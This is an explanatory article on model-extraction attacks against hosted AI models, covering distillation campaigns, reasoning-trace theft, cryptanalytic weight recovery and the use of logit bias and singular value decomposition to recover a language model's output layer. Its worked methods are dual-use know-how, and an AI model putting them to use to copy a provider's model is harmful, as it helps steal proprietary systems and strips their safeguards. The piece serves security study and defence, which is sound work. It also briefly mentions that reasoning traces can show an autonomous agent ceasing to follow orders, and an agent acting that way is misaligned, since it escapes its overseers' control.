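# Model-extraction attacks on hosted models: attack classes, regression tests and the measurement of leakage

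## What a hosted model returns and what an attacker tries to copy

Model extraction, also called model stealing, is the use of a machine-learning model's answers to recover its weights (the numbers set by training), its structure or its abilities. The targets are hosted models, which run on a provider's servers. Customers send inputs and receive outputs over a network through an interface called an inference endpoint, while the weights stay with the provider. In the simplest version, as RAND's *Model Extraction* describes it, an attacker collects thousands of input-output pairs from a language model and trains a copycat on them for a fraction of what the original cost. Other versions recover some of the actual weights, or reasoning that the provider meant to keep hidden. Which versions an attacker can attempt depends on what the endpoint returns.

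### From input to returned fields

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. When a client sends a prompt p, the serving system splits it into tokens, and every layer of the network except the last turns them into an internal vector of h numbers. The length h is the hidden dimension. The last layer, the output layer, is a matrix W with one row per vocabulary token and h columns. Multiplying W by the internal vector gives one raw score, or logit, for each token that could come next. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the whole model in one line, with g standing for everything before the output layer:

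f(p) = softmax(W · g(p))

The vocabulary has many more entries than the internal vector. Meta's first Llama models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192. The model therefore computes a long list of logits from a much shorter list of numbers, and attacks on the output layer exploit this redundancy.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. For a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Their natural logarithms, the log-probabilities, are about −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408. Each log-probability is the logit minus the same constant, here about 2.408, so a client who sees the log-probabilities of all the tokens knows the logits up to an added constant.

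A sampler then picks the next token at random according to the probabilities, the system appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Clients can usually influence the draw. A temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and a setting called top_p limits the draw to the most likely tokens. Some endpoints also accept a logit bias, a number that the client adds to the logit of a chosen token before the softmax. In the toy example, a bias of 3 on the last token raises its probability from 0.090 to 0.665. Endpoints that return log-probabilities generally return only the highest few, but an attacker can use a bias to push any token into that group. OpenAI's API (application programming interface, the documented set of requests that a customer's software can make) used to allow a bias between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens. OpenAI and Google both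 changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them what an attacker could do with logit bias.

Information is lost at each step from internal vector to printed word, though less than one might expect. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three open vision-language models and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was present. They then trained simple classifiers to recover facts about the image from the models' internal vectors and logits. The classifiers could recover nearly everything about the scene from the internal vectors, whereas the reply carried one bit. The two highest logits held mostly information that could change the reply, such as noise in the picture. With more logits, the classifiers could also identify an object's size and material, even though the question mentioned neither. Many leading APIs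 expose the top 20. The experiment measured leakage about the input rather than the weights, but an extraction attacker reads the same numbers.

The client receives a response made up of several fields. *Create a model response*, the reference page for OpenAI's Responses API, lists the text and, on request, the log-probabilities of each token and its top alternatives. A sample response from OpenAI also shows the sampling settings, a field for a reasoning summary and a count of the tokens used.

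Reasoning models also write a step-by-step reasoning trace before the visible answer, but the large providers no longer return it in readable form. The client may get a summary and a reasoning block, which is the full trace in encrypted form. The client sends the block back on the next turn so that the model can use its earlier reasoning without the provider having to store it. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues showed in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) that attackers could recover the hidden text from such blocks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

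### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

"Copying a model" can mean several things, and an attack that succeeds by one standard can fail badly by another. The usual terms come from *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), which covers classifiers, models that assign each input one of a fixed set of labels.

The closest copy an attacker can hope to make from a model's answers is a functionally equivalent one, which gives the same output as the original on every possible input. The answers aren't enough to recover the exact weights, because different weights can produce identical answers. In a common type of network, for example, one can double all the weights leading into a neuron and halve those leading out, or shuffle the neurons within a layer, without changing any answer. Fidelity is a weaker standard than functional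 equivalence. It is the probability that the copy and the original choose the same label on inputs drawn from some distribution the attacker cares about. Task accuracy measures how often the copy gives the true label, whatever the original gives. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) distinguishes the two by the labels used for scoring, with fidelity treating the original's output as the correct label and accuracy using the labels in the dataset.

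Suppose an original model sorts ten photographs into cats and dogs and gets the last two wrong. Three copies might then score as follows.

| Model | Photographs it gets wrong | Task accuracy | Fidelity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9, 10 | 8/10 | n/a |
| Copy A | none | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| Copy B | 9, 10 | 8/10 | 10/10 |
| Copy C | 1, 2 | 8/10 | 6/10 |

Copy A is more accurate than the original but does not reproduce all of its answers. Copy C is exactly as accurate as the original, yet the two disagree on four of the ten photographs. Copy B agrees with the original on all ten, but this does not establish functional equivalence, because the two might disagree on another photograph.

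Which score matters depends on the attacker's motive. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief who wants a working product would be satisfied with Copy A. An attacker who wants a stand-in for practising attacks on the real service needs Copy B, because an input that fools it is more likely to fool the original.

The fidelity of a copy trained on a model's answers seems to have a limit. Jagielski and colleagues gave a simulated attacker the original model's training settings and its training images, which came from the clothing-picture dataset Fashion-MNIST. The copies agreed with the original on about 93.4% of test images. Fixing the random seeds as well raised this only to 93.7%, and small variations in the graphics processors' arithmetic accounted for the remaining disagreement. On random noise, agreement fell to between 59% and 66%. Exceeding this limit requires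 solving for the weights directly, which researchers have done for small networks. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) call complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters.

Carlini and colleagues use "fidelity" for agreement on all inputs, which the older paper calls functional equivalence. Matching labels is a poor fit for a language model's free text, because two answers can differ in every sentence and still mean the same thing. Anyone reporting the fidelity of a copied language model therefore has to say what counted as agreement.

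### What the attacker has to work with

Whether an endpoint resists extraction depends on who is attacking it. A threat model writes those assumptions down.

Carlini and colleagues split an attack's query budget into token cost, which is roughly the attacker's bill, and query cost, which is roughly the attack's duration, since most APIs limit each client's request rate. An attack can be low on one measure and high on the other. Reported budgets differ enormously. Carlini and colleagues took the entire output layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, whereas Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns to train copies that together used more than 16 million exchanges.

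A query budget means little unless we know what data the attacker already has. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. With only the answers to 4,000 queries, an attacker trained a copy that was 86.5% accurate. With 250 queries, a large pool of unlabelled images and a training method that could use them, the copy reached 88.0%. A query limit that looks strict against an attacker without extra data therefore barely slows one who has it. Prior knowledge of the original model helps in a similar way, for instance if the provider built it on a public model.

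In distillation, an attacker trains a copy (the student) on the outputs of the model under attack (the teacher). The student's abilities depend partly on how many of these outputs the attacker obtains and partly on the compute available to train on them (Frontier Model Forum, *Adversarial Distillation*, 2026). In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues argue that most evaluations overstate how well defences work, because they measure the student straight after distillation, when an attacker could keep training it. When the researchers continued with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, some defences that had looked effective failed. A threat model should therefore state what the attacker can do after the last query as well as before it.

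The remaining dimension is the interface profile, which covers the inputs a client may control and the outputs the endpoint returns. Jagielski and colleagues list five increasingly detailed levels of output for classifiers: the label alone, the label with its score, the top few scores, all the scores, and raw logits. A current language-model endpoint does not fit neatly into these levels because it returns text, summaries and encrypted blocks together.

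Any client can measure response timing, though no provider lists it as a field. Carlini and colleagues exclude it by assumption. Most of the evidence for this kind of leak involves attackers who are closer to the hardware than an ordinary API customer. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions cache timing and electromagnetic measurements against models on local devices and in federated learning. Carlini and colleagues cite an attacker on the same server as the model who recovered the sizes of all the hidden layers.

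| Returned field or client control | Class of attack it enables | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Training a copy | One training example per query; for linear models, enough for functional equivalence |
| Full probabilities or logits | Solving for exact weights; recovering the output layer; training a copy | Precise numbers to put into equations, and a richer training signal than a label |
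| Top log-probabilities | Recovering the output layer; training a copy | A partial view of the logits, which a logit bias can extend |
| Logit bias | Recovering the output layer | Brings tokens from outside the top few into view |
| Text | Training a copy | Worked answers for a student to imitate |
| Reasoning summary | Training a copy, especially of reasoning ability | An outline from which to rebuild an approximate trace |
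| Reasoning block | Recovering hidden reasoning | The full trace in encrypted form |
| Token counts | Recovering hidden reasoning, in support | A check on whether a recovered trace is complete |
| Timing | Recovering structure through side channels | Indirect signs of the computation, chiefly to an attacker near the hardware |

Sources disagree on how much more useful full reasoning traces are than summaries for training a student model. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that students given exact traces outperformed those given summaries on coding and defensive security work. Javaheri and colleagues got equivalent gains in reasoning from data that current APIs readily provide. OpenAI's students had only light reinforcement learning after distillation, which may account for some of the difference. If Javaheri and colleagues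 are right, hiding the trace makes extraction harder but doesn't prevent it.

### Neighbouring attacks

Three other attacks are often called model extraction or reported alongside it. Recovering training data means getting a model to reproduce documents it memorised. Stealing a system prompt means recovering the hidden instructions that a developer places before the user's text. Copying weight files means breaking into a server, and it gives the attacker the exact weights without querying the model.

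Zhao and colleagues' survey of language models counts the first two as model extraction, so figures from different surveys may not cover the same thing. Extraction is easier to distinguish from a break-in. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation against its models that began in July 2026. OpenAI says the operators worked through interactions with the model and did not break the company's encryption or compromise a database.

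### Why providers care, and who else needs the fields

Providers have a commercial reason to worry about copying, because a competitor can acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. They put at least as much weight on safety. Anthropic argues in its first post that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop the original from helping with dangers such as biological weapons, and its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) repeats the point. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* also treats copying as a safety issue. Both companies are injured parties, and Anthropic's first post asserts the loss of safeguards without measuring it. The loss is still plausible, because filters and monitors that run alongside a model are not part of its answers, and an attacker chooses which answers to train on.

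Distillation itself is common practice. Anthropic says leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI offers distillation tools to its business customers.

Honest users also use the fields in the table. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) shows that logits can serve as a signature of a particular model, so a customer can check which model is running behind an endpoint and detect certain kinds of unannounced update. The paper concludes that these benefits outweigh the harm to providers, and warns that the more effective protections either interfere with permitted features such as logit bias or require expensive changes to the model's architecture. Developers who do not want a provider to store their conversations rely on reasoning blocks to carry the model's reasoning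 from one turn to the next. O'Shei objects to any hiding of the reasoning trace because customers pay for those tokens and because the trace often gives the first sign that an autonomous agent has stopped following orders, early enough to stop it.

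## Recovering exact weights by solving for them

A model computes its answer by doing arithmetic on its weights, so each precise answer gives an attacker an equation in which the weights are the unknowns. With enough equations, the attacker can solve for them. The simplest models can be recovered with a handful of queries. For deep networks, cryptographers have taken six years to progress from recovering a few hundred weights to recovering about a million, and their largest demonstrations used information that a real attacker would lack.

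### Linear models

Logistic regression is a classifier with a single step. It multiplies each of d input features by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b (the bias), and converts the total z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out that anyone who receives p can undo the conversion:

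ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

The right-hand side is linear in d + 1 unknowns, so an attacker needs d + 1 queries, chosen so that no equation follows from the others. Suppose the secret weights are 2 and −1 and the secret bias is 0.5.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Returned p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
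| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

If a model of this kind reads images of 784 pixels, an attacker can recover all its weights with 785 queries. Rounding the probabilities makes the recovered weights less accurate but does not prevent the attack. With two decimal places, the attacker would see 0.62 and 0.92 and estimate the first weight at about 1.95.

### Reading weights from a bend

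Most research on deeper models concerns networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network is a linear function of its input as long as no neuron switches on or off. When one switches, the slope changes abruptly. Cryptographers use the term "critical point" for an input at which some neuron's sum is exactly zero.

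An attacker who queries the one-neuron network f(x) = 3 max(0, 2x − 1) at 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 gets 0, 0, 0.6 and 1.2. The first two points lie on a line with slope 0 and the last two on a line with slope 6, so the attacker can work out that the function bends at x = 0.5, where the lines meet. But the attacker can't learn from any query that the 6 came from an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, because 6 max(0, x − 0.5) and max(0, 6x − 3) are the same function as f.

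When a network has several inputs, the attacker measures the bend in different directions. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula f(x + δ) + f(x − δ) − 2f(x) for a small step δ from a critical point x. Where the network is linear, the two steps cancel and the result is zero. Suppose a neuron contributes 3 max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1) to the output. At its critical point, a step of 0.1 along x₁ gives 0.6 and a step of 0.1 along x₂ gives 0.3, so the first weight is twice the size of the second. Taking both steps together gives 0.3 rather than their sum, 0.9, so the two weights have opposite signs. The attacker has now found the neuron's signature, which is its weight vector (2, −1) up to an unknown multiplier.

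The size of the multiplier does not matter. Attackers simply scale every signature to length 1 and let the next layer absorb the difference.

The sign of the multiplier matters because it determines on which side of the bend the neuron is active. An attacker cannot find the sign from the slope change alone. Both 3 max(0, 2x − 1) and 3 max(0, 1 − 2x) bend at x = 0.5, and both slopes rise by 6 there, the first from 0 to 6 and the second from −6 to 0. In a larger network, the slopes of other neurons could easily hide this difference, since 3 max(0, 2x − 1) equals 3 max(0, 1 − 2x) + 6x − 3 for every x. An attacker who picks the wrong sign will miscalculate what the neuron passes to the next layer.

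### Layer by layer

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used these ideas to build a general attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). They treated the network like a block cipher, a standard kind of encryption that also alternates secret linear steps with publicly known nonlinear ones. Their attack recovers the first layer first. The attacker can then compute that layer's output for any input and attack the remaining layers as a smaller network.

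This works because a neuron's critical points form a flat surface when plotted against the inputs to its layer. For a first-layer neuron, those are the model's own inputs. A deeper neuron's surface folds in the space of the model's inputs wherever it crosses the surface of an earlier neuron, but it is flat when plotted against the outputs of the preceding layer, which the attacker can now compute.

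The 2020 attack found signatures in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. It found signs by guessing. A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible combinations of signs, so each extra neuron doubles the work. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) lists the 2020 targets as a network with one hidden layer and about 100,000 parameters (weights and biases) and one with two hidden layers and 620 parameters.

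In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a way to tell which side of a neuron's critical point is active without guessing. Starting at the critical point, the attacker nudges the input so that the neuron's sum rises, then nudges it the other way. On the active side the change passes through to later layers, and on the inactive side the ReLU blocks it, so the side that moves the output more is probably the active one. They demonstrated this on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, but took the signatures as given. *Beyond Slow Signs* later ran both stages together on networks of at most 100 hidden neurons and found that recovering signatures took most of the time. *Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have extended practical extraction from three hidden layers to eight.

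All these attacks need logits, and Carlini and colleagues note that the logits must have 64-bit precision, because the attacker calculates slopes from tiny differences between outputs.

### When the endpoint returns only a label

Withholding the numerical outputs of a linear model does little to protect its weights, even though a single label hides the slope. In the logistic regression example, the label changes where 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 = 0. An attacker who starts from (0, 0) and searches along each axis finds that the label flips at x₁ = −0.25 and x₂ = 0.5. The reciprocals of these values, −4 and 2, are in the same ratio as the weights. Finding each flip by bisection takes few queries, because every query halves the interval containing it.

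In a deep ReLU network, the boundary between two labels consists of flat pieces. It can change direction where it crosses a neuron's surface of critical points, so the attacker can detect some critical points from labels alone. Carlini and colleagues call these places dual points. Their attack, presented at the Eurocrypt conference in 2025, runs as follows:

1. Pick two random inputs with different labels and bisect the line between them to find a point on the boundary.
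2. Find a second boundary point nearby and follow the straight line through both until the boundary turns away. The turn marks a dual point.
3. Measure the direction of the boundary on each side of the turn, using one bisection per input feature.
4. Collect many dual points and group those that belong to the same neuron.
5. Compute each neuron's signature and sign, then move on to the next layer.

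With three input features, two flat pieces of the boundary meet in a line that lies in the neuron's plane of critical points. Two such lines determine the plane, and the direction perpendicular to it is the neuron's signature. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) proves that two distinct dual spaces, the higher-dimensional equivalent of these lines, are enough to recover the signature of a first-layer neuron with three or more inputs. Neurons in deeper layers may need many more.

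To find a neuron's sign, the attacker moves along the boundary in both directions from a dual point until a neuron in a later layer switches. The switch tends to come sooner on the active side, so each dual point gives an estimate of the sign. The attacker takes a majority vote over about 100 dual points for each neuron in the first layer and about 1,000 for each neuron in later layers.

Carlini and colleagues reported extracting all 935,370 parameters of a network that classifies CIFAR-10 images, with four hidden layers and 832 hidden neurons. The only earlier label-only attack had succeeded on networks of at most four neurons, and would have needed 2²⁵⁶ steps on this one. However, the demonstration relied on access that an outside attacker would not have, because the researchers calculated the boundary's directions from the model's weights and watched its internal states to see neurons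 switch. They also left out the time needed to group the dual points, which they estimated at "weeks of computation" for a straightforward version.

An attacker also learns less from labels than from logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 produce the same label as logits of 20, 10 and 0, or of 12, 11 and 10. Biswas and colleagues show that an attacker can therefore rebuild the classifier without learning the original output weights or the probabilities that go with each label.

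### Is label-only extraction really polynomial?

The Eurocrypt attack is polynomial only if the attacker can find dual points for every neuron with reasonable effort. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argue in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that this condition often fails in deep networks. Some neurons are active for almost every input, and an attacker who never sees such a neuron switch off cannot locate its critical points.

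They trained networks with 20 layers of 256 neurons on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST, and measured how often each neuron switched. Among the neurons that switched least in each layer, the chance of switching shrank exponentially with depth. The number of dual points the attack found for a neuron was proportional to how often it switched. An attacker who can make N queries will therefore probably miss any neuron that switches less than once in N inputs.

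An attacker can leave out neurons that are almost always off, since this rarely changes the copy's answers. But a neuron that is almost always on contributes to nearly every answer. When Ito and colleagues left out one such neuron in the ninth layer, the weights they recovered for the tenth were slightly wrong, and collecting more dual points eventually stopped helping. The errors carry forward into every later layer.

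Their remedy treats an always-active neuron as linear, because its ReLU never changes its input. The attacker can merge the neuron with the next layer and recover the combined weights from that layer's critical points. In tests, the method recovered almost exactly the subspace spanned by up to 13 always-active neurons in a layer. It can't separate several such neurons from one another, but this doesn't affect the model's outputs while they all stay active.

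The seriousness of the objection depends on what counts as success. If the attacker wants a copy that matches the original on every possible input, Ito and colleagues have shown that the work required can grow exponentially with depth. The attacker can still obtain a copy that fails only on inputs too rare for anyone to find, which would be just as good for most thieves. Carlini and colleagues had excluded neurons that don't help shape the boundary, and considered them unlikely in normally trained networks. The evidence against that view comes from plain 20-layer networks on two small datasets, whereas the network Carlini and colleagues targeted had four hidden layers.

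Sign recovery was a second weak point. Tang and colleagues tested the boundary-walking method, which takes polynomial time in theory, on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons. Individual votes were right only 52% to 57% of the time. Some of the wrong signs looked reliable, so an attacker could not tell which signs to recheck and would have needed an exponential search of up to 2⁵² combinations. On a smaller MNIST network, the search could reach 2⁸² combinations.

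### The attacks of late 2026

Tang and colleagues replaced the walk with a comparison of the boundary's directions on the two sides of a dual point. The direction on the active side includes the neuron's own contribution, which makes it longer on average, so each comparison counts as a vote on the neuron's sign. They combined these votes with a system of equations and got every sign right on both networks. Neither network required guessing, but this doesn't prove that none ever will. They also assumed that the attacker already had the earlier layers and all the signatures.

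In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) sped up the grouping step that the Eurocrypt demonstration had skipped. The original method compares dual points in pairs with a slow calculation. They instead compute an approximate signature from each dual point and group the points whose signatures are nearly parallel. For 2,000 dual points, this cut the time from about 847 hours to about one minute. On a network with the same layout as the 935,370-parameter one, they estimate that the old method would have taken 94 years for the first layer alone, compared with a little over six hours for theirs.

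*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) describes the most complete attack so far. Its method for recovering signs also compares boundary directions, and it reuses dual points already collected. Given exact signatures, the method found 506 of 510 signs in a five-layer network from 50 dual points per neuron, compared with 337 for boundary walking. Ito, Miura and Todo then carried out the whole attack on trained networks using only labels, and the copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of random inputs.

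Carlini and colleagues have also updated their paper with an attack that uses only labels. According to Ito and colleagues, Carlini's team tested it on an artificial network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, whose weights they had set by hand in a way that makes signs much easier to find. The distinction between trained and constructed targets is real, though Ito and colleagues are rivals with a claim to priority at stake.

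The table lists the size of the model in each attack and the resources the attack used. Each attack relied only on labels and any inside information listed in the last column.

| Attack | Hidden layers × neurons | What it recovered | Queries | Running time | Inside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 4 × 64 | Signatures in layers 1 and 2, and 26 of 64 in layer 3 | 21 million, 1.8 billion and 4.9 billion | 3 minutes, 4.2 hours and 6.6 hours | None |
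| Chen and colleagues | 3 × 256, then 64 | Signatures in layer 1, and 238 of 256 in layer 2 | About 7 million per layer | 6.4 and 4.2 hours | Slopes, for finding dual points |
| Tang and colleagues | 8 × 64 | All 512 signs | 2.4 billion (estimated) | 28 minutes | Earlier layers, signatures and boundary directions |
| Tang and colleagues | 3 × 96, then 32 | All 320 signs | 440 million | 39 minutes | Earlier layers and signatures |
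| Ito and colleagues | 4 × 16 | Every neuron except those almost always off | 5.3 billion | 2 to 4 minutes, plus collecting dual points | None |
| Ito and colleagues | 6 × 16 | Every neuron except those almost always off | 106 billion | 47 to 66 minutes for signatures, plus signs and collecting dual points | None |

The networks in the last two rows have about 14,000 parameters each. The shallower one took roughly 390,000 queries per parameter and the deeper one 7.5 million. Adding two layers raised the total number of queries twentyfold because the researchers collected 20 times as many dual points. Two depths are too few to show whether the number of queries grows exponentially with depth, but the attack already takes billions of queries on networks this small.

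Other work has relaxed the assumptions about the target. Chen and colleagues recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier that applies the same weights at many positions in the picture, with 2.1 billion queries in under 13 hours. Most attacks assume that the attacker knows the network's layout. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can work out a convolutional network's layout from the recovered weights, because the pattern of zeros shows how large a patch of the image each neuron takes as input. They identified the layout of every network they tested, with few extra queries.

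Biswas and colleagues extended the label-only method to Leaky ReLU, a variant that shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero. Although their experiments used the original model's internal values, their two CIFAR-10 copies agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of inputs. On small artificial networks, when the researchers stopped using the original's weights to help find signs, the recovered signs became less accurate, yet agreement between copy and original stayed high. A copy may therefore give the right answers with the wrong weights, so a test for weight recovery has to compare the weights themselves.

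### Why these methods stop short of production language models

These papers attack small classifiers, so we have to infer what they imply for language models from the conditions the attacks rely on. Ito and colleagues list four in their 2025 paper: the attacker knows the architecture, the attacker can submit any real-valued input, the model computes with high precision, and the model is a fully connected ReLU network. Production language models violate at least the last three.

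The input condition is probably the hardest for an attacker to meet. Every method for deep networks in this section depends on moving the input by tiny amounts in any chosen direction. A text endpoint accepts only tokens, each of which the model converts into a fixed vector. No token lies a millionth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so the attacker cannot use bisection. Images offer finer control, but an ordinary image file allows only 256 levels per colour channel. An endpoint that accepted raw input vectors would remove this obstacle, so providers have good reason to check that none of theirs do.

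These attacks are also poorly suited to the architecture of language models. Language models use attention layers, which multiply quantities computed from the input by one another, and most use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. The slope of such a network's output changes gradually, so there are no sharp critical points to find. This protection could weaken, as researchers have already adapted the attacks to several other activation functions.

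Low numerical precision also makes these attacks harder. Providers commonly run language models using numbers of 16 bits or fewer. In one common 16-bit format, the representable values near 10 are 0.0625 apart, so a change of 0.01 in a logit of 10 disappears. Attacks that see only labels face the same problem, because the model still rounds its internal calculations, which makes the decision boundary ragged at small scales. Ito and colleagues call both their 2025 attack and the Eurocrypt attack "entirely theoretical" because numerical errors build up from layer to layer. Their 2026 attack overcame those errors, but only in networks 16 neurons wide.

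The networks are also small. Even the one with 935,370 parameters is thousands of times smaller than a language model with 7 billion. The 106 billion queries spent on the six-layer network are about 6,600 times the total for the three distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported. At 1,000 queries a second, they would take more than three years.

The providers most exposed to equation solving are therefore those that host small models with numerical inputs, such as a credit-scoring formula that returns a probability. The output layer of a language model is nearly as simple. No ReLU or attention comes after it, and an attacker can recover much of it from the logits without fine control over the input.

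## Recovering a language model's output layer and dimensions

A client never sees the internal vector that enters a language model's output layer W, so an attacker can't write equations with known inputs, as they can for logistic regression. The logits still reveal information about W. They far outnumber the entries in the internal vector, so they must satisfy fixed linear equations that depend only on W.

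### Counting the dimensions

Suppose a toy model has four tokens and a hidden dimension of two, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the internal vector is (a, b), the logits are a, b, a + b and a − b. The third logit is always the sum of the first two, and the fourth is their difference. A client can discover both rules by comparing responses, without knowing W.

| Prompt | Internal vector (hidden from the client) | Logits |
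|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 1, −1 |
| C | (2, 1) | 2, 1, 3, 1 |
| D | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, −1 |

Response C is twice A plus B, and response D is A plus twice B. Once the client has A and B, every later response is some combination of the two. The same holds for a real model with a hidden dimension of h. If the client stacks n responses as the columns of a matrix Q, then

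Q = W · H

where the columns of H are the n internal vectors. Because W has only h columns, Q cannot contain more than h independent responses, however many prompts the client sends. The number of independent responses is the rank of Q, and it reaches h once the client has sent at least h sufficiently varied prompts.

Real responses contain rounding errors, so no response is an exact combination of the others. The client therefore uses the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into perpendicular directions and assigns each one a size, or singular value. The toy responses have singular values of 5.48, 2.45, 0 and 0. Two of these are nonzero, so the hidden dimension is 2. In a real model, rounding turns the zeros into very small numbers, so Carlini and colleagues look for the largest ratio between one singular value and the next. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension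 of 2,048, the number of sizeable singular values rose with each query until it reached 2,048, then stopped rising. Defenders can use the same count as a pass criterion when they test an endpoint.

The method came within one of the true dimension on five of the six open models tested. On GPT-2 Small it returned 757 instead of 768, because the model's internal vectors used only 757 directions at its usual precision. The other 11 appeared in 64-bit arithmetic, with much smaller singular values. The method therefore measures the number of dimensions a model uses, which can be lower than the number in its configuration file. The attacker doesn't need the whole vocabulary, since any set of more than h tokens is normally enough.

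Endpoints return log-probabilities rather than logits, which usually adds one to the count of independent directions. The two differ by a constant that is the same for every token but varies from prompt to prompt, so the extra direction moves all the tokens up or down together. The client can remove it by subtracting each response's average log-probability from all its values.

| What the client stacks | Singular values in the toy example | Count |
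|---|---|---|
| Logits | 5.48, 2.45, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Log-probabilities | 7.79, 2.09, 0.83, 0 | 3 |
| Log-probabilities minus their average | 3.55, 1.54, 0, 0 | 2 |

The one exception is when some combination of W's columns raises every logit by the same amount. Subtracting the average then also removes a genuine dimension, and the count is h − 1.

A similar drop of one in the dimension count reveals how a model rescales its internal vector just before the output layer. Most language models use either LayerNorm or a simpler method called RMSNorm. LayerNorm first subtracts the vector's mean, which confines it to h − 1 dimensions, and then usually adds a fixed bias, which brings the count back to h. If the client subtracts the average of all the responses from each one, the bias cancels and the count falls to h − 1. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, so the count stays at h. Carlini and colleagues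 saw the drop in two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, as expected for models that use LayerNorm.

### What the recovered matrix leaves out

The decomposition also yields a linearly transformed copy of the output layer W. It writes Q as U · Σ · Vᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values. The first h columns of U · Σ equal W · G for some invertible h × h matrix G that the attacker doesn't know.

No query can reveal G, because W · v equals (W · G) · (G⁻¹ · v) for any internal vector v. In the toy model, doubling the first column of W and halving the first number in every internal vector leaves all the logits unchanged. Carlini and colleagues prove that the earlier layers of a transformer, the standard design for language models, can always compensate for some such changes. The relations between tokens stay the same whatever G is, so the third row of the recovered toy matrix is still the sum of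 the first two.

For the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, W has about 131 million entries and G about 17 million, so the attack recovers most of the information in the layer. Some of the remaining uncertainty could in principle be removed. When a model normalises its internal vector, only rotations and reflections leave every output unchanged, which roughly halves the number of unknowns, but the team had no efficient way to use this. The team also points out that providers often store weights in 4 or 8 bits, and that only one choice of G should produce entries that are all values this precision allows. Finding that G means solving a type of integer problem that is intractable in general, though particular cases may be easier.

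A tester scores a recovered matrix by finding the G that brings it closest to the true W and measuring the remaining difference. On the six open models, the typical error per entry was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix. This scoring requires the true weights, so an attacker has to judge success in other ways.

### Rebuilding logits from limited outputs

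The attack described so far assumes that the endpoint returns a logit for every token. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production endpoint that did, but an attacker can use logit bias to recover the missing logits.

Take again the three-token model with logits of 2, 1 and 0, behind an endpoint that returns only the top two log-probabilities. The third token never appears. If the client gives it a bias of 3, the endpoint returns −0.408 for the third token and −1.408 for the first. The difference is 1, and taking away the bias of 3 leaves −2, so the third logit is 2 below the first. The constant that the softmax subtracts is the same for both tokens, so it cancels. In general, if R is the top token, B the bias, z the original logits and y the returned log-probabilities, then

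zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

If an endpoint returns five log-probabilities per query, the client can measure four new tokens each time, because the fifth log-probability is for the reference token R. Measuring a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries per prompt.

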